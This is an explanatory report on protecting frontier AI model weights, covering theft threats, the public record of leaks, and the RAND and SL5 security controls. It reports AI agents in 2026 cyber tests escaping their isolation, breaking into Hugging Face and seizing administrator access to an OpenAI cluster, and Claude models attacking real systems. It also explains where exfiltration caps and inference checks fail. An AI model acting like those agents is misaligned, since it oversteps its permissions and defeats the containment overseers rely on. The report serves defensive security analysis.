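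The result depends heavily on the 98% figure, which is an illustration rather than a measured rate. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of a leak among 50 people falls to about 5%. A 2% rate would mean one thief for every 50 people with access, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025. Either the true rate is much lower or many thefts have stayed secret. In both cases there is reason to keep the group small, because each person added increases the risk.

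Insiders matter most for models a company has not released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that an outsider would probably find such a model no easier to steal than one on public sale, and possibly harder. It therefore considers outsiders only when they work with an insider.

### When the attacker governs the territory

Within its own borders, a government can order a company to hand over data or send the police to seize the machines, which takes neither secrecy nor hacking skill. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Myanmar is not a leading cyber power, so a state's class on RAND's scale is a poor guide to what it could take on its own territory.

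RAND notes that a military takeover abroad would be enormously costly and would probably provoke serious retaliation. These deterrents are much weaker when the data centre is on the state's own territory, because police can raid it without an invasion. Raiding a foreign company's data centre would still cause a diplomatic dispute and frighten off investors.

Running a model abroad gives the host government an opportunity to take the weights, whether or not it intends to. A data centre that answers customers' requests normally needs a copy of the weights, and the host government has legal power over the building and the people who work there, regardless of who owns the chips. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42.

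A secret order to a supplier may be a greater danger than a raid. The developer would notice a raid at once and could ask its own government to respond. But RAND notes that governments can compel suppliers by law or make secret agreements with them, and the developer might never find out. A raid or an order might still not produce a usable copy, because that also depends on how the weights are encrypted and who controls the keys.

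The developer can limit its loss by sending only released models abroad and keeping the more valuable unreleased ones at home. States have similar powers over employees who travel. RAND mentions an American NASA employee whom US border officials detained and pressured into letting them search a work phone.

Wherever weights are stored, some government has power over them. If an American developer keeps its weights in the United States, American courts and agencies can demand access to data under American law. Storing weights at home is therefore a sensible precaution against foreign rivals, but it doesn't limit what the developer's own government might do with the model.

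### What a rival company can do

A rival company has no police or border guards, but it can openly hire a developer's staff, buy access to the developer's models, or partner with the developer or one of its suppliers. A state needs these methods less, though it can use them through companies it controls.

Hiring a developer's former employees mostly brings know-how rather than weights. The 2026 RAND study added former employees to its list of routes because they take what they know with them, but the earlier list for weights doesn't include them. An employee who copied the weights before leaving would be stealing them, and a new employer that used the copy would be taking a serious legal risk.

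A rival that buys access to a model usually gets answers through the API, which it can use for distillation. Some arrangements put the weights on a customer's or partner's own premises, where the developer depends on contracts and technical barriers to keep them from being copied. Business relations can also serve as cover for theft. The US Department of Justice accused the Chinese company Huawei of using its dealings with American firms to steal trade secrets.

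The law deters companies most from taking the file itself. Under the US Economic Espionage Act, stealing trade secrets is punishable by up to ten years in prison. A court can fine a convicted company up to three times what the secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so the fine for stealing its weights could approach $1.5 billion. The owner can also sue for damages and ask a court to forbid the use of the stolen weights.

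These penalties work only if someone can prove the theft. A company that used stolen weights only internally would be harder to catch than one that sold a product based on them. But it would still need engineers to run the model, and any of them might later join a competitor or go to the authorities. A state can reduce that risk by classifying the project and imprisoning anyone who talks about it.

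## What does the public record of thefts and leaks show?

No leading AI developer has publicly confirmed the theft of weights from any of its frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of any model's weights. But in October 2026 criminals reached incomplete model weights belonging to customers of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. Most other known cases are leaks by people who had permission to hold a copy, thefts of documents and code, or break-ins to email and internal forums. In 2026 several companies also had to report intrusions by their own AI agents.

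An older case also seems to conflict with the finding. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small American company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, said that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Files that appeared to contain its image models were soon circulating online, and hobbyists built on them. The company mentioned only software and source code, which may be why the case doesn't count as a confirmed theft of weights. NovelAI had adapted its image models from one that anyone could download, so the case is weak evidence about how well frontier developers guard their own models.

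### The Fireworks breaches

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, noticed that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It first said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On November 9 it said that, in a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached datasets, incomplete model weights, and passwords and digital keys that open other systems (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). A second break-in on October 24, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, exposed more customer data.

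It is unclear whether anyone copied the weights. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said that the October 6 breach "impacted" incomplete models, which could mean that someone viewed the files or took them. "Incomplete" could refer to a model partway through training, which may already work fairly well, or to a fragment of a finished model's file, which may be useless. Fireworks mainly sells access to open-weight models, so its customers probably often stored adapted versions of models anyone can download. A thief would gain the adaptation, which could matter a great deal to the customer but is far from a frontier model.

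Fireworks blames the breaches on a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, so the intruders were probably not after weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security staff, who have investigated several such cases, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million at some organisations. With stolen credentials, criminals can use the best models on the victim's account without moving terabytes of data or paying for chips. The lack of known weight thefts by criminals may therefore owe as much to this easier alternative as to good defences.

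Fireworks' first bulletin was out of date within about five weeks. A company that says a few days after a break-in that it has found no evidence of access may be honest, but its investigators have hardly started. In mid-November, Fireworks had still not said how the intruder first got its credentials.

### Leaks by authorised recipients

In the two best-known leaks of weights, nobody had to break into the developer's systems. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete those that people had already downloaded. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had assessed the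 risk of a leak. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Outsiders can't tell whether the leak influenced that decision.

The Mistral leak came to light in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's own models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mensch responded mildly, suggesting that the uploader might at least credit the company. The leak did Mistral little commercial harm because the company released a stronger model, with closed weights, the following month.

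Both companies had relied on others to honour their terms, and in each case it took only one person breaking them to make the weights available to everyone. The leaks were obvious because the people responsible published the files, whereas someone who steals weights for private use leaves no such sign.

### Thefts of everything but weights

The clearest criminal case involves Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between 2022 and 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software behind Google's AI supercomputers, but did not contain model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit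 a foreign government. The case shows that an employee could take valuable AI secrets over many months, even from a company as experienced as Google. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, which take up far more space than two thousand pages of text.

xAI's case against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, rests so far on allegations. The company sued in August 2025, claiming that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI as well, and in February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to file a better one, because xAI had not plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. As far as the public filings show, xAI accused Li of taking trade secrets and not weights. The suits also illustrate how hard it is to connect a departing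 employee's files to a rival's conduct, even when the owner knows who took them.

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public might still not know about the breach if sources had not told the newspaper.

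States have broken into Microsoft at least twice in recent years. In May and June 2023 a group that US officials link to China read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's services, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The group used a stolen digital key to pass as a legitimate user. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. From November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service read the email of senior Microsoft executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them in January 2024 and said in March that they had used information from those emails to reach some of its source code.

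There is no public indication that either group took or looked for model weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an infiltration of Microsoft's email as an example of security breaches at leading AI companies, and Microsoft is far larger and more experienced in security than most of them. Stolen email can also help an attacker prepare a later theft, for instance by showing who looks after which systems.

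Companies sometimes leak secrets without being attacked. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code runs around the model and does not include its weights. The "theft" in the title refers to distillation (training one model on another's outputs) through mass accounts, not to stolen weights.

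### AI agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, running commands over many steps to pursue a task, and each was supposed to be confined to an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they escaped this isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the flaw was in the customer's code, not in Modal's own systems.

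Most of the agents were trying to do well on the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere. Many had already found what they needed to score full marks, but wrongly believed that the grading required more and carried on for days.

The agents' actions inside OpenAI bear more directly on the security of weights. Between July 13 and July 19 they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, a group of linked computers that supported virtual machines for such tests. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible and said it was tightening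 access to model weights in general. There is no public report that any weights left the company, and control of a test cluster is not the same as access to the machines that store weights. Still, such control would have helped a human intruder trying to steal weights.

The isolation failed partly because the separate test computers relied on shared infrastructure, so a weakness in that infrastructure affected all of them. Defensive layers that share a component have the same problem.

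OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They closed the gaps they knew of, testing resumed, and by July 8 agents had found new ways out. The alert that led to the full investigation came on July 19, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

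The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). By July 4 their traffic had put an internal service out of action. A state's hackers would take much more care to go unnoticed. On the other hand, the agents started inside OpenAI's systems, ran with reduced safeguards and had a great deal of computing power, none of which an outside attacker could count on. The incident is therefore better evidence of what an insider, or an outsider who has already broken in, could do than of how hard it is to break in.

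Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to defeat a barrier to reach it, as OpenAI's agents had. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they were doing. None of the disclosures describes a model gaining access to Claude's own weights.

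Other laboratories have had similar incidents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites news reports that models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. So many cases within a few months suggest that laboratories share a weakness in how they contain their tests. A company that wrongly believes a test machine is cut off from the internet could make the same mistake about a machine that holds weights.

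### AI as an aid to attackers

Attackers can now use AI for work that once required skilled people. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output. This account comes from Claude's developer, which could see the attackers' requests but had a less complete view of what happened at the targets.

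In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, and offered it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence that the model was better at finding flaws in practice was less clear. An attacker needs both skills, but exploitation alone matters a good deal when companies are slow to fix flaws that are already public.

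Restricting one model helps only for a limited time. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills, which would put the best of them in October 2026 at roughly the level closed models had reached that spring. OpenAI also expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did in July. If the next campaign used an open model, a company in Anthropic's position would not see it.

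Defenders also gain from progress in AI. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse the July attack, so neither the attackers' data nor any exposed credentials had to leave the company. It is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. The finding of no confirmed theft covers years in which AI gave attackers little help, so even if nobody succeeded in those years, the record is less reassuring about 2027.

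### How much the lack of confirmed thefts proves

The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that nobody has succeeded or that some thefts went unnoticed. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a successful theft is to become public, which varies greatly between thieves.

The public record is fairly good evidence that no one has stolen a frontier model and put it online, but poor evidence about whether a state has stolen one and kept it secret. If someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that such a theft would have a 20% chance of becoming public by now, finding no report of one should lower the estimate only to about 26%. If the thief is instead a criminal or an activist who would sell or publish the weights, so that the theft would have a 90% chance of becoming public, finding no report should lower a 30% estimate to about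 4%. These percentages are only illustrations, but the contrast holds over a wide range of them.

The lack of public reports is also stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If each theft has the same 20% chance of becoming public, a single theft would stay secret 80% of the time, but ten independent thefts would all stay secret only about 11% of the time. The record therefore fits occasional theft of weights by states better than routine theft, unless one intelligence service carried out all the thefts by the same undetected method.

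The known cases offer some idea of how long intrusions go unnoticed or unreported:

| Case | Began | Victim noticed | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 |
| Chinese group at Microsoft | May 2023 | June 2023 | July 2023 |
| Russian group at Microsoft | November 2023 | January 2024 | January 2024 |
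| OpenAI's agents | May 2026 | First signs in May, full investigation in July | July 2026 |

The delays range from about two months to almost two years. Typical delays are probably longer, because the table can include only cases that someone discovered and disclosed. In two of the five cases, the public learned of the incident from a prosecution or a newspaper rather than from the company. A theft in the second half of 2026 could easily still be unknown to the public today, even if the victim had already discovered it.

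The most direct evidence to help separate the two explanations would be a stolen copy in use. Developers can build identifying patterns into a model's weights or behaviour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on how to tell whether one model descends from another. It adds that making these patterns survive later changes to the model is an unsolved problem. The patterns also help only if outsiders can examine the copy, as users could with Miqu. They could not examine a copy that a state ran on a closed military network.

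Rapid progress by a foreign competitor would be much weaker evidence of theft. Chinese companies might catch up through their own research, and in a September 2026 advisory the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI blame distillation.

Governments may already know more than the public does. An intelligence service that has penetrated a rival's network might see stolen weights there. A defector or a leaked document could eventually reveal a theft, as leaked documents revealed the scale of American cyber operations in 2013. Compulsory reporting could reveal thefts sooner, but current rules have gaps. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report the theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service would not have to be reported. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers serious security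 breaches more broadly, but its signatories report to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. Outsiders would learn more than they can now even from a yearly count of confirmed thefts that named no companies.

Reporting rules can't reveal a theft that the victim has missed. A company can estimate how often it would miss one by hiring skilled testers to copy a harmless file as large as its weights and recording how often its security staff catch them. If staff catch 19 attempts out of 20, the absence of alarms in ordinary times is some evidence that nothing has been stolen, but if they catch only two, it is very little evidence. No frontier developer has published results of this kind. The nearest substitute is an unplanned test at OpenAI in 2026, when hundreds of the company's own agents stayed active as noisy intruders for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing.

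## What do physical and technical controls do, and where do they fail?

Protecting weights mostly means keeping few copies, letting few people near them, and restricting every route by which data can leave. RAND's 2024 study lists many measures for each security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, has written a newer draft for the top level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Banks, armies and computer security teams already use most of these controls, but they are harder to apply to a frontier model because staff and customers use its weights all day.

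### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can't guard copies it doesn't know about. At SL2, which is meant to stop professional opportunists, RAND wants weights stored only on servers, never on laptops. The company should also block stray copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the level for criminal groups and insiders, the weights should be kept in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. Researchers shouldn't be able to make their own copies, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new full copy.

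RAND's SL3 list also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own programs on the weights if the output is capped, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. These limits burden researchers most. Many of their existing tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give the user the full weights and so don't meet SL3.

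At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so one dishonest or frightened employee can't approve a change alone. If each of 50 employees is 99.9% likely to be loyal, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 5%, but the chance that at least two are is only about 0.1%. The benefit is smaller if a spy service recruits colleagues in pairs, or if the second person approves changes without reading them. An outsider who has taken over two employees' computers could also supply both approvals. At SL4, the level for ordinary state operations, RAND therefore requires changes to the code that controls access to the weights to wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so that other staff have time to notice and block them.

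For SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Colleagues' observations may be as useful as formal checks. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covered only convicted employees, so the figure probably overstates how often colleagues would notice a careful spy.

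### Guarded and searched rooms

A thief who reaches the machines may be able to carry terabytes out in a bag, even if the network is tightly restricted. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the servers. Guards check the premises for intruders about once an hour and search for unauthorised devices about once a month. SL4 also bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines, and requires that even two people acting together can't get in without someone else's approval. SL5 requires several armed guards at all times, forbids anyone to work with the system alone, and has staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices.

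The SL5 Standard bases its building rules on those the US government uses for rooms where it handles its most sensitive intelligence. According to the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. All wireless equipment is forbidden, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked in an approved container. The developer's own security chief certifies the building, and the task force isn't sure how much assurance this gives compared with government certification.

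RAND expects that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device. Walls and guards also do little about side channels, such as a computer's power use, unless the builders plan for them. The policy institute IAPS judges in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Independent researchers can't easily check, because manufacturers keep their designs secret. Private guards, even armed ones, can't stop a government that sends soldiers or police to a building on its own territory.

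### Interfaces that never hand over the file

Most people who work with a model only need to ask it questions, or to adjust it and see what changes, and can do both without reading its weights. RAND's SL3 list therefore forbids even authorised staff to read the weights file directly, and suggests three arrangements for different kinds of work.

For routine work, staff use only functions that the security team has certified. A function that accepts text and returns text is enough to run the model, and a similar pair of functions can support further training without revealing the weights. Certification is difficult because a function that reveals a little about the weights with each use might reveal all of them after enough uses.

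Researchers who need to run their own code can do so on a server that caps its output. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and elsewhere gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte (GB) a month for each researcher, with a hard limit of 50 accounts. For a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 GB), 50 full quotas would add up to 600 GB a year, far more than the 10 GB that a 1% limit allows. The quota is a strong defence against one dishonest researcher, who would need about 83 years to take the whole file, but a weak one against somebody who controls most of the accounts.

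For work that fits neither arrangement, engineers can use the weights freely on an isolated network in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to extend to many people.

At SL4, RAND calls for every connection between the weights and the outside to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs, because it no longer trusts software alone to keep an interface narrow. The programs on machines with access to the weights also need a thorough review. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail this review because they rely on so many outside components, and that securing or replacing them would take a very large effort.

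### How the requirements rise

The table sets out RAND's main requirements for the three highest levels. Each level also includes everything to its left.

| Control | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A few centrally managed locations on dedicated machines | A physically separate set-up with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or special secure hardware |
| People | 100 with capped output, 50 with direct access, 20 able to copy | Stricter vetting and some monitoring of those with direct access | Nobody works with the system alone |
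| Approval | Two people for sensitive code, several for a full copy | At least 24 hours for others to object to changes in access code | Several people for anything leaving the isolated network |
| Building | Two locked doors or checkpoints, regular searches | Guards and electronic systems on every route, no phones or laptops | Several armed guards, weekly inspection of equipment |
| Output | A cap on some interfaces, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | A hardware cap on all connections, for example 5% a year | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
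| Weights in use | No special hardware | Confidential computing, when available | For production, weights only inside secure hardware |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | Also a dedicated team looking for unknown flaws |

The company has to change how it makes decisions as well as what it buys. At SL4 the security team can veto decisions about products and working conditions, even commercially important ones. At SL5 the company leaves a broken service down if repairing it would require connecting an outside device to the isolated network. It also keeps no backup way to decrypt its weights, so losing a key makes that copy permanently unusable. A company that competes on speed will find these rules harder to accept than paying for guards.

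### The conflict with serving customers

A commercial model must answer outside requests at any hour, so the machines that hold its weights must constantly send out data. RAND's study assumes that frontier models need to be available online, and says that this makes them hard to isolate. A company that sells access to a model also keeps a working copy of the weights in every data centre that serves customers.

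RAND's output limits are far below what a large public service would need. SL4 caps a model's yearly output at 5% of its size, which for a 1 TB model is 50 GB, or about 137 MB a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 23 million English words a day, which could be plenty for a research group. A public service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would exceed the cap by a factor of about 7,300. The developer could spread its customers across many sites, each with its own cap, but an attacker who got into several could extract data up to their combined limit.

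Security experts disagree about whether output caps are worth having. Some whom RAND interviewed called them an incredibly useful tool that hardly affects legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a cap that would barely affect a research cluster would shut down a public chatbot.

The SL5 Standard firmly supports caps on outgoing data, but only for systems that don't serve the public. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* requires hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. This limit holds even if an attacker has taken over every program undetected. The task force lets each developer set the limit, and says the approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. A developer can send less out by moving systems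 that need a lot of data inside the protected area, or by removing a model's working notes from its answers before they leave.

### Checking the answers on their way out

A public service can't cap its traffic so tightly, but it can check whether its answers are genuine. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who already controls an inference server and tries to smuggle the weights out within ordinary-looking answers. The time this takes depends on three quantities:

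days needed = size of the weights ÷ (daily traffic × share of the traffic the attacker can use)

If a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, an attacker who can use all of it could in principle steal a 1 TB model's weights in about a day. If a check cuts the usable share to 0.5%, the attacker can take only 5 GB a day and needs 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues report a share below 0.5% for the largest model they tested, which is why their figure is more than 200 days.

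Their check works because a language model's choices can be repeated. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed can recompute which token the server should have picked. The recomputed token doesn't always match, because different machines round numbers slightly differently. Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation and used it to estimate how likely an uncompromised server would be to produce each token. The check detects larger departures from the model's normal behaviour, so the variation sets an upper limit on how much an attacker can send unnoticed.

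Checking answers is typically three to ten times faster than generating them, because a computer can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token. The check also catches bugs, which may give companies a reason to install it even if they aren't worried about theft.

The experiments used four open-weight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The largest has 30 billion weights and would take up about 60 GB in a common format, so the 1 TB example assumes that the result carries over to a model many times that size. Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-alarm rates for their main result, below 10⁻² (one in 100) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (one in 10,000) in the list of contributions. In a million checks on honest output, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100, which a security team could perhaps investigate.

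The scheme assumes that an attacker may control the machines that answer customers, but not the separate verification server, which runs on its own isolated hardware and software. This server needs the correct seed. It also has to run the model, so the company must protect one more copy of the weights, though it can keep that copy on a machine built for security rather than speed.

The check covers only data that leaves as model output, so it doesn't protect against stolen backups, break-ins at the machines where developers build models, side channels, or someone carrying a drive out of the building. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude cases where a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because its answers would then match the output the verifier is checking for.

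A check is useful against a fast theft only if someone acts on the alarm in time. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before people can intervene, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may be worthless by the time they finish. Their figure of 200 days applies to an attacker who stays below the detection threshold. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could still try to finish within a day, so the system needs an automatic cut-off. In 2026, OpenAI took 54 days to get from its agents' first unauthorised internet access to a full investigation.

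File size is also a weaker barrier than it looks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) and other research on compression suggest that a thief may not need to move the whole file. RAND advises defenders to assume that the weights are effectively at most a tenth of their stored size. On that assumption, the 200-day theft would take 20 days. Because a released model leads open ones by only about half a year, the thief would then gain most of that lead instead of very little. With the same tenfold reduction, RAND's SL4 cap of 5% a year would protect the weights for about two years, which is still longer than most models stay valuable.

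### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption protects weights while they are stored or moving between sites. A thief who takes an encrypted drive can't read the weights without the key, so the developer can concentrate on guarding a short key instead of terabytes of data. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption for stored weights from SL2 upwards, with all keys in a dedicated management system. Encryption costs little and works well, but the computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and an attacker who controls that computer can wait and copy them then.

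Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip sets aside a protected area that even the machine's operating system and administrators can't read. It produces a cryptographic proof of which software is running there, and the owner releases the weights only if the proof is correct. Software in the area then decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answer. If everything works, a cloud company can run a model for a developer without being able to copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe using the technique to keep customers' data private from the company running the model.

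RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. However, RAND requires that the key to the weights originate in the protected area and never leave it. The area must run only code that people have audited and signed in advance, and that code must be unable to output the weights or the key. The hardware must also resist physical attack, but RAND said in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not.

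*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that confidential computing on Nvidia's recent AI chips controls who may read the chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because the chip needs them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Someone who can probe the hardware directly may therefore still recover them. On machines without this protection, physical access alone can be enough. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers reconstructed an entire neural network by monitoring the traffic between a server's main processor and its AI chip. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* adds that chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop, and that part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor also being secure.

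Confidential computing therefore protects well against remote hackers and curious administrators, but much less well against whoever owns the building. A developer that rents machines abroad most wants protection from that owner or the government behind it, so for now the developer also has to rely on guards and contracts.

Many companies don't use the technique, and Jain and colleagues say that most models run without it. They estimate that it adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20%, and every component that handles the weights has to support it. They propose scattering the weights across a chip's memory in an order that only the authorised software knows, so that the weights would be hard to reassemble from a raw copy of the memory. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, this barely slowed the models down. This method makes theft harder but not impossible, and it fails against an attacker who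 controls the operating system.

All encryption also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and some of these assumptions are under review after findings in late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack doesn't break current US standards but expected it to improve. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to further, unpublished findings about weaknesses in cryptography. They said these findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

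None of this means that anyone can decrypt stored weights today. Lattice methods are mostly used to exchange keys and sign messages, while stored files usually rely on a different kind of cipher. But an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Weights lose their value quickly, so this matters less for them than for diplomatic secrets. A developer can prepare by making its encryption easy to replace and by adding protections that don't depend on encryption, such as a physical cap on output.

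### Complete isolation and the SL5 Standard

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. This isolation removes most remote attacks, which is why both RAND and the SL5 Task Force build their highest security level around it. But the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme still reached machines on an isolated network, and RAND cites reports that a recruited insider and compromised suppliers helped. Stuxnet only had to get a small program in, though, whereas someone stealing weights has to get a very large file out.

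RAND's SL5 list caps data leaving the isolated network at 50 GB a month, across all forms of communication, and requires several people to approve each transfer. If the effective size of a 1 TB model is 100 GB, the whole model could leave within the cap in two months. For a model of this size, security therefore depends more on the people who review the transfers than on the cap. The fixed cap gives more protection as models grow.

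The SL5 Standard is a plan for the buildings and staff that isolation requires. The task force published it in March 2026 and updated it on June 4. It contains 43 controls in 10 families and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The controls are written as additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so companies already following it can see what is new. This early version, 0.1, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as facilities, chips and trained people. SL5 would also require most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

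Under the standard, the developer's research network has no outside connections. Inside it, smaller areas called weight enclaves hold the machines that use the weights directly, and these machines run only approved and signed software. The SL5 Task Force's *Isolation of System Components* requires each enclave to stay within one building and bars direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings. Data too large for the output cap must be carried on encrypted drives under guard. This makes it difficult to train one model across several sites, which normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training, and the task force admits that such training may prove infeasible.

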